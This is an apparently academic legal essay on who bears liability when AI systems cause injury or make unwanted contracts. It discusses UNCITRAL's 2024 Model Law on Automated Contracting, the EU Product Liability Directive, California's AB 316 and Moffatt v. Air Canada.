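Seng and Tan rely partly on the claim that existing systems are "weak AI" without true autonomy. That claim is less convincing now that AI agents carry out long and varied tasks with little supervision. Their legal point holds up better, because a machine still isn't a person in law, however capable it becomes.

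The principle helps the visitor, but even if the swerve was the company's own act, a court would still have to decide whether it was careless, because people are not normally liable for every injury they cause. Judging the swerve by the standard of a human driver would fit Soyer and Tettenborn's view that a decision that would create liability if a person made it should also create liability if a machine makes it.

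Lim and Morgan (2024), in *Tort Law and AI*, similarly argue that the law should neither encourage nor discourage new technology that is as risky as the system of work it replaces, and that victims should not lose rights because of the change. If the furniture maker had employed a careless forklift driver, the visitor could have recovered damages from the company, and should not lose that claim because the company used a robot instead.

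### How much of tort law needs to change

Herbosch believes existing tort law is mostly adequate and criticises "technological exceptionalism", the assumption that AI is so different that it needs new rules. Herbosch thinks AI largely resembles traditional products, and that its distinct problems come mainly from very complex or opaque systems and from cases where the benefits of using AI go to other people. In Herbosch's view, these problems need targeted changes.

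Herbosch also separates people who choose to rely on AI, such as a driver who turns on an autonomous car, from people who have no say in it, such as a patient who does not know that a hospital is using AI. The visitor is like the patient, while the furniture maker is like the driver, at least for its purchasing system. A single rule about "the person behind the machine" does not distinguish between the two groups.

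Soyer and Tettenborn would change more, and would divide cases by the kind of harm. They propose strict liability for personal injury and death, a special fault-based regime for injuries to dignity or reputation, and existing tort law for everything else. A 2020 European Parliament plan would have applied strict liability to a list of high-risk AI applications. Soyer and Tettenborn found it too indeterminate and thought the claimant's interest mattered more than the abstract level of risk.

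Under their proposal, the visitor would not have to prove fault. Existing law, which they consider generally adequate for routine automated trading, would still govern the purchase of the unwanted fittings. Their proposal does not rely on Article 12, and it is more convincing than the 2015 proposal because they explain why a broken leg deserves different treatment from a bad purchase.

Cvetković's *Black Box as a Justification for Strict Liability for AI-Related Damage* (2025) instead links strict liability to high-risk systems whose internal workings are hard to interpret. Such a rule might not cover a simple robot that followed a painted line into the walkway, even though the visitor's injury would be the same.

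Glavaničová and Pascucci (2022), in *Vicarious liability*, start from cases where it seems fitting that somebody should answer for a wrong that an AI machine caused, but nobody seems a fitting person to do so. For machines with design defects, they propose making the manufacturer vicariously liable. If the robot's design was at fault, the manufacturer could fix it in every warehouse at once. The proposal would be less attractive if the furniture maker had disabled the robot's speed limit.

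### Causation and very large losses

Once a court has identified the right defendant, the visitor must still prove that the robot caused the injury. That is easy if the robot hit the visitor, but harder if the visitor slipped on a wet floor while jumping out of its way. When an AI gives advice, it may be unclear whether better advice would have changed the outcome. Herbosch compares this with medical malpractice, where courts already handle cases about patients who might not have recovered even with proper treatment.

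The defendant also has to be able to pay. The furniture maker can probably insure against a broken leg, but the same rule might apply to a small company whose AI agent shuts down a hospital network or a port. A judgment for €500 million against a company with assets of €2 million would leave most of the loss with the victims. Compulsory insurance could cover some of the shortfall, but Soyer and Tettenborn warn that heavy liability in a field with no claims history may make developers essentially uninsurable.

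## The UN Model Law of 2024 and the laws of 2025 and 2026

In 2005 UNCITRAL left the courts to decide the legal consequences when a machine learns, or sends a message nobody could have anticipated. It returned to these questions after the Czech government proposed in 2018 that the secretariat monitor legal developments on AI and smart contracts, which are programs that can carry out a contract automatically. In 2019 the secretariat included the validity of actions by AI systems and "associated liability" among possible topics, and in April 2023 the working group considered draft principles that touched on liability. But the Model Law on Automated Contracting (the Model Law), which UNCITRAL adopted in July 2024, does not allocate liability.

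UNCITRAL (2025) published the Model Law with a Guide to Enactment, as it had done with the 1996 text.

### The systems and contracts it covers

Article 1 defines an automated system as a computer system that can act "without the necessary review or intervention of a natural person". Because of the word "necessary", a system still meets the definition if an employee happens to be watching it. The system may be deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, or non-deterministic, producing output that can vary within a range of probabilities. The Model Law therefore expressly covers the unpredictable systems that the Convention's commentary had mentioned only as a future possibility. Kerstin Kern, who researches AI in supply chains, argues in *From Code to Consent* that UNCITRAL's earlier texts do not adequately address AI's autonomy.

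UNCITRAL avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision" because they might imply that a system has an independent will. It used "actions" instead of "decisions". Čerka and colleagues, by contrast, had started from systems that make their own decisions.

The Model Law is wider than the Convention in two ways. It can apply to consumer purchases, subject to consumer protection law, and an "action" can include a physical movement. UNCITRAL gave the example of a device that opens a pipeline valve to make a delivery. A robot that unloads fittings at the buyer's dock could therefore be performing an action under the Model Law. The swerve that broke the visitor's leg is still not an "action", because UNCITRAL meant operations that a party may wish to rely on in contracting, and a collision is not one of them.

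### Attribution under Article 7

Article 7 gives effect to any procedure that the parties to a contract have agreed on for attributing a system's actions. The procedure might be in a framework contract or in the rules of a trading platform that both parties have accepted. Without such a procedure, the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". Nobody can avoid attribution merely because the outcome was unexpected. Article 7(4) leaves the legal consequences of attribution to other law.

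To identify the user, a court would look for the person with the strongest link to the action. In paragraph 66 of the Guide, UNCITRAL listed factors that may be relevant:

- who deployed the system;
- who controlled its operating parameters and the action;
- who benefited from the action;
- the nature and purpose of the contract;
- trade usages and the parties' established practices.

The user does not have to know about each operation that the system carries out.

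This fallback rule helps to choose between the person for whom a system was "programmed" and the person for whom it "is operated", a choice the Convention's commentary had left open. UNCITRAL's earlier texts assumed that the parties ran their own systems or had someone run them on their behalf. In paragraph 62 of the Guide, UNCITRAL instead assumed that parties also use third-party systems over which they have limited control. A furniture maker that rents its purchasing software would normally be the user, and the software's order would be attributed to the furniture maker. Any claim it has against the developer depends on other law.

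### The order for 10,000 fittings

If Singapore, whose law governs the furniture maker's contract, had enacted Articles 7 and 8, Article 7 would attribute the order for 10,000 fittings to the furniture maker, which used the system to buy them. The company could not avoid this by arguing that it had expected an order for 100.

Article 8 might still release it. The article is in square brackets, which mark it as optional, because the drafters thought that existing law could already deal with unexpected outputs and that a special rule might interfere with it. A legislature that enacts Article 8 would prevent the supplier from relying on the order if two conditions are met:

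1. The furniture maker could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The supplier knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the furniture maker did not expect it.

Article 8 would have little effect for the AI systems that UNCITRAL mainly had in mind if, as the supplier might argue, anyone who uses an unpredictable system should expect strange orders. UNCITRAL explained that the first condition concerns the particular action when the system carries it out, and that the type of transaction and the parties' past dealings may be relevant. An order a hundred times the usual size would probably meet that condition. The furniture maker's case would be much weaker if the same software had ordered far too many screws in March and the company had left it running unchanged.

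The second condition depends on what the supplier could see. If the furniture maker had bought 100 fittings every month for a year, the supplier should have noticed that something was wrong with an order for 10,000. If this was its first order, 10,000 might look like an ordinary quantity for a large factory.

The supplier's sales process might also be automatic, so that no employee saw the order. Under the words "could reasonably be expected to have known", the furniture maker would not have to prove that anyone at the supplier noticed the mistake. A court could ask what a reasonable supplier with the same sales records would have known. But UNCITRAL decided against a general rule on establishing a party's state of mind when a machine acts for it. One suggestion during the drafting was to look at how the system was designed and the circumstances in which the party put it into operation, but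 UNCITRAL left judges to identify the relevant factors.

If the furniture maker meets both conditions, the supplier cannot use the order to claim €200,000. Article 8 does not turn the order into one for 100 fittings, so whether the parties have a smaller contract or none depends on national law. If the furniture maker fails to meet either condition, it can still rely on the national law of mistake, which Article 8(2) preserves.

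The parties can also agree to a different result. A trading platform could require every member to honour any order its software places, and a furniture maker that had accepted those terms could not use Article 8 to avoid such an order.

This relief is narrower than the one the delegates discussed in 2001, which took account of a person's control over the software. Under Article 8, a buyer with no control over its software still has to pay if the seller had no reason to suspect a mistake.

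### Breaking the law through a machine

Under Article 10, a party cannot escape the consequences of breaking a rule of law just because it used an automated system, unless the law provides otherwise. UNCITRAL intended this to cover failure to perform a contract as well as breaches of laws on matters such as personal data. For example, if the furniture maker's system fails to pay an invoice, the company cannot defend itself by blaming the system.

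The drafters first considered requiring the operator to ensure that its system complied with the law. They dropped the idea because the operator may be a third party, while the Model Law deals with the parties to a contract. Article 10 removes an excuse without creating a new duty, so the visitor with the broken leg would still have to find a rule that the furniture maker had violated.

### What the Model Law means for the 2015 proposal

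UNCITRAL's view of the nature of AI is close to that of Čerka, Grigienė and Sirbikytė. In paragraph 61 of the Guide, UNCITRAL described automated systems as "tools with no independent will or legal personality" and wrote that their output should be attributed to persons. It revived the comparison with tools, which its commentary on Article 12 omits, and applied it to systems whose output nobody can predict, as the 2015 article did. It also rejected, at least for contracts, the legal personality that Čerka and colleagues favoured in 2017.

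UNCITRAL contradicted Čerka, Grigienė and Sirbikytė's inference from responsibility for a computer's messages to liability for damage. In paragraph 60, UNCITRAL explained that attribution under Article 7 links an output to a person rather than to the system, and does not concern consequences such as liability. It added in paragraph 71 that attribution will ordinarily be a preliminary step before a court applies liability rules from other law. Calling AI a tool therefore helps a court only with attribution.

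Čerka and colleagues chose the person on whose behalf the computer was programmed, and Canale understood them to mean the owner. UNCITRAL also departed from their proposal here, choosing the user in Article 7. Ownership is not among the factors in paragraph 66, although that list is not exhaustive. If a finance company owns the purchasing system and leases it to the furniture maker, the furniture maker is still the obvious user.

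Paragraph 7 offers the best support for extending the contract rule by analogy. UNCITRAL wrote there that the Model Law does not seek to address AI outside contracts, but that its concepts and principles "may offer guidance to States" on such issues, and it specifically mentioned laws on non-contractual obligations. A defender of the 2015 proposal could cite this as an invitation to use ideas from contract law in tort.

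However, one of those principles is that attribution is separate from liability, so a judge who followed the guidance would still need a rule of tort law to make the robot's user pay.

### UNCITRAL's work in 2026

In May 2026 the secretariat published a draft that merges six UN texts on electronic commerce, including the Convention and the Model Law. UNCITRAL (2026) stated in the accompanying note that the Model Law has "updated and supplemented" the Convention's provisions on automated contracting. The Convention remains in force for the states that joined it, but a lawyer looking for UNCITRAL's current position on Article 12 would also have to read the Model Law.

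The secretariat also raised the possibility of applying Article 7 outside contracts. The merged text would cover commercial activities and trade-related services, which may include dealings with public authorities. If an importer's software sent a wrong customs declaration, the extended rule could attribute it to the importer. This is probably the closest UNCITRAL has come to the 2015 proposal. But UNCITRAL described the extension as a default rule for data messages, and its draft keeps the paragraph that leaves legal consequences to other law, so the extension would not give the visitor a claim.

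UNCITRAL discussed the draft at its session in New York from 29 June to 10 July 2026. *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026), an account by observers from the International and Comparative Law Research Center (ICLRC), reports that state delegations supported further work on the merger. The observers thought it too early to determine the form and final scope of the new text.

ICLRC reports that at the session UNCITRAL also told its secretariat to cooperate with the European Law Institute and other expert organisations on model contract terms for automated contracting. The secretariat had reported the institute's invitation to write these terms in its *Work programme of the Commission* (2026). The terms could matter a great deal in practice, because the parties' agreement takes priority under both Article 7 and Article 8. A standard clause might decide who pays for 9,900 unwanted fittings before any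 court considers what the parties expected, but it could not bind a visitor who never signed it.

### Enactment and current contract law

UNCITRAL's records do not yet show any enactment of the Model Law. UNCITRAL's (2026) overview of its texts, updated on 1 September, has columns for model laws up to 2022 but none for the 2024 text.

In May 2026, Mauritius passed a law on the subject without adopting the new attribution rule. *The Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026* replaces the term "electronic agent" with "automated message system" and adds a section that closely follows Article 12 of the Convention. The section also covers contracts that machines perform, as an optional paragraph of the Model Law does. The Act contains nothing like Article 7 or Article 8 of the Model Law, and it takes effect only on dates fixed by proclamation.

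Other countries may follow by way of the Commonwealth, whose secretariat published a Model Law on Digital Trade in 2025. According to the Cambridge International Law Journal, that model law covers automated contracting.

In the United States, 49 states have adopted UETA, the uniform act of 1999, and its rules already apply to AI shopping agents. *From Chatbot to Checkout*, published by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data policy, describes services from OpenAI, Perplexity and Amazon that let people buy goods through an AI system. It concludes that such systems can probably bind their users under UETA. A shopper whose agent buys a kettle without asking for final confirmation may therefore have to pay for it.

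The Future of Privacy Forum adds that individuals may be able to cancel a purchase if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error, and that providers cannot remove this protection by contract. This is one reason providers use confirmation prompts and spending limits. The protection may not cover mistakes made by a shopper's own agent, because section 10 of UETA is worded for an error that an individual makes while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent. A shopper who types 12 instead of 1 into a shop's automated checkout fits that wording better than one whose own agent orders 12 kettles by itself.

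### Compensation for defective AI in the European Union

Legislators have mostly decided who pays for harm outside contracts without comparing AI to a tool. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, which was in doubt under the 1985 directive because software is intangible.

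The manufacturer pays if a defective product injures someone, even if the manufacturer was not careless. The visitor would have to prove the defect, the injury and the causal link between them. A court can presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when required to. It can also presume a defect or causal link if the visitor shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

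Under the directive, a court deciding whether a robot is defective must also consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after it goes on the market. A manufacturer can often escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after that point, but not if the cause was software or an update still under the manufacturer's control. The visitor might therefore have a claim even if the robot learned to swerve in the furniture maker's warehouse.

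This result differs sharply from the 2015 proposal, because the company that produced the tool pays for its defects. The furniture maker would not be liable under the directive merely for using the robot, although it could be if it had substantially modified it. The directive also would not cover the furniture maker's loss on the unwanted fittings, because it compensates only individuals.

The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped people who sued a provider or user of AI for fault, but it would not have made users liable without fault. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so national tort law still governs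 the claim if the visitor sues the furniture maker for careless use of the robot.

### The autonomy defence in California and Canada

California took a different approach in Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the visitor's accident had happened in Los Angeles, neither the manufacturer nor the furniture maker could have avoided liability by arguing that the robot acted autonomously.

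The law does not determine which of those companies is liable or make either strictly liable. The visitor still has to prove negligence, a product defect or some other ground for compensation. Defendants keep their other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The furniture maker could not argue that the robot acted on its own, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen the swerve. The California legislature thus accepted one consequence of the idea that AI is a tool, that a defendant cannot avoid liability by blaming the machine, but it did not adopt a general rule that the person behind the machine must pay.

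Air Canada tried a version of the autonomy defence in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), before the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly indicated that a passenger could apply for the reduction after travelling. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, and Air Canada later refused to refund the difference.

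Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, for which the airline was responsible. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

Of these examples, *Moffatt* is the closest to the 2015 proposal, because the tribunal treated the chatbot's words as the company's own in a tort claim. But the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, and the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline was not liable simply because the chatbot was its tool. Moffatt also had to show reasonable reliance on the advice, so a passenger who had bought the ticket before consulting the chatbot would have had a much harder case.
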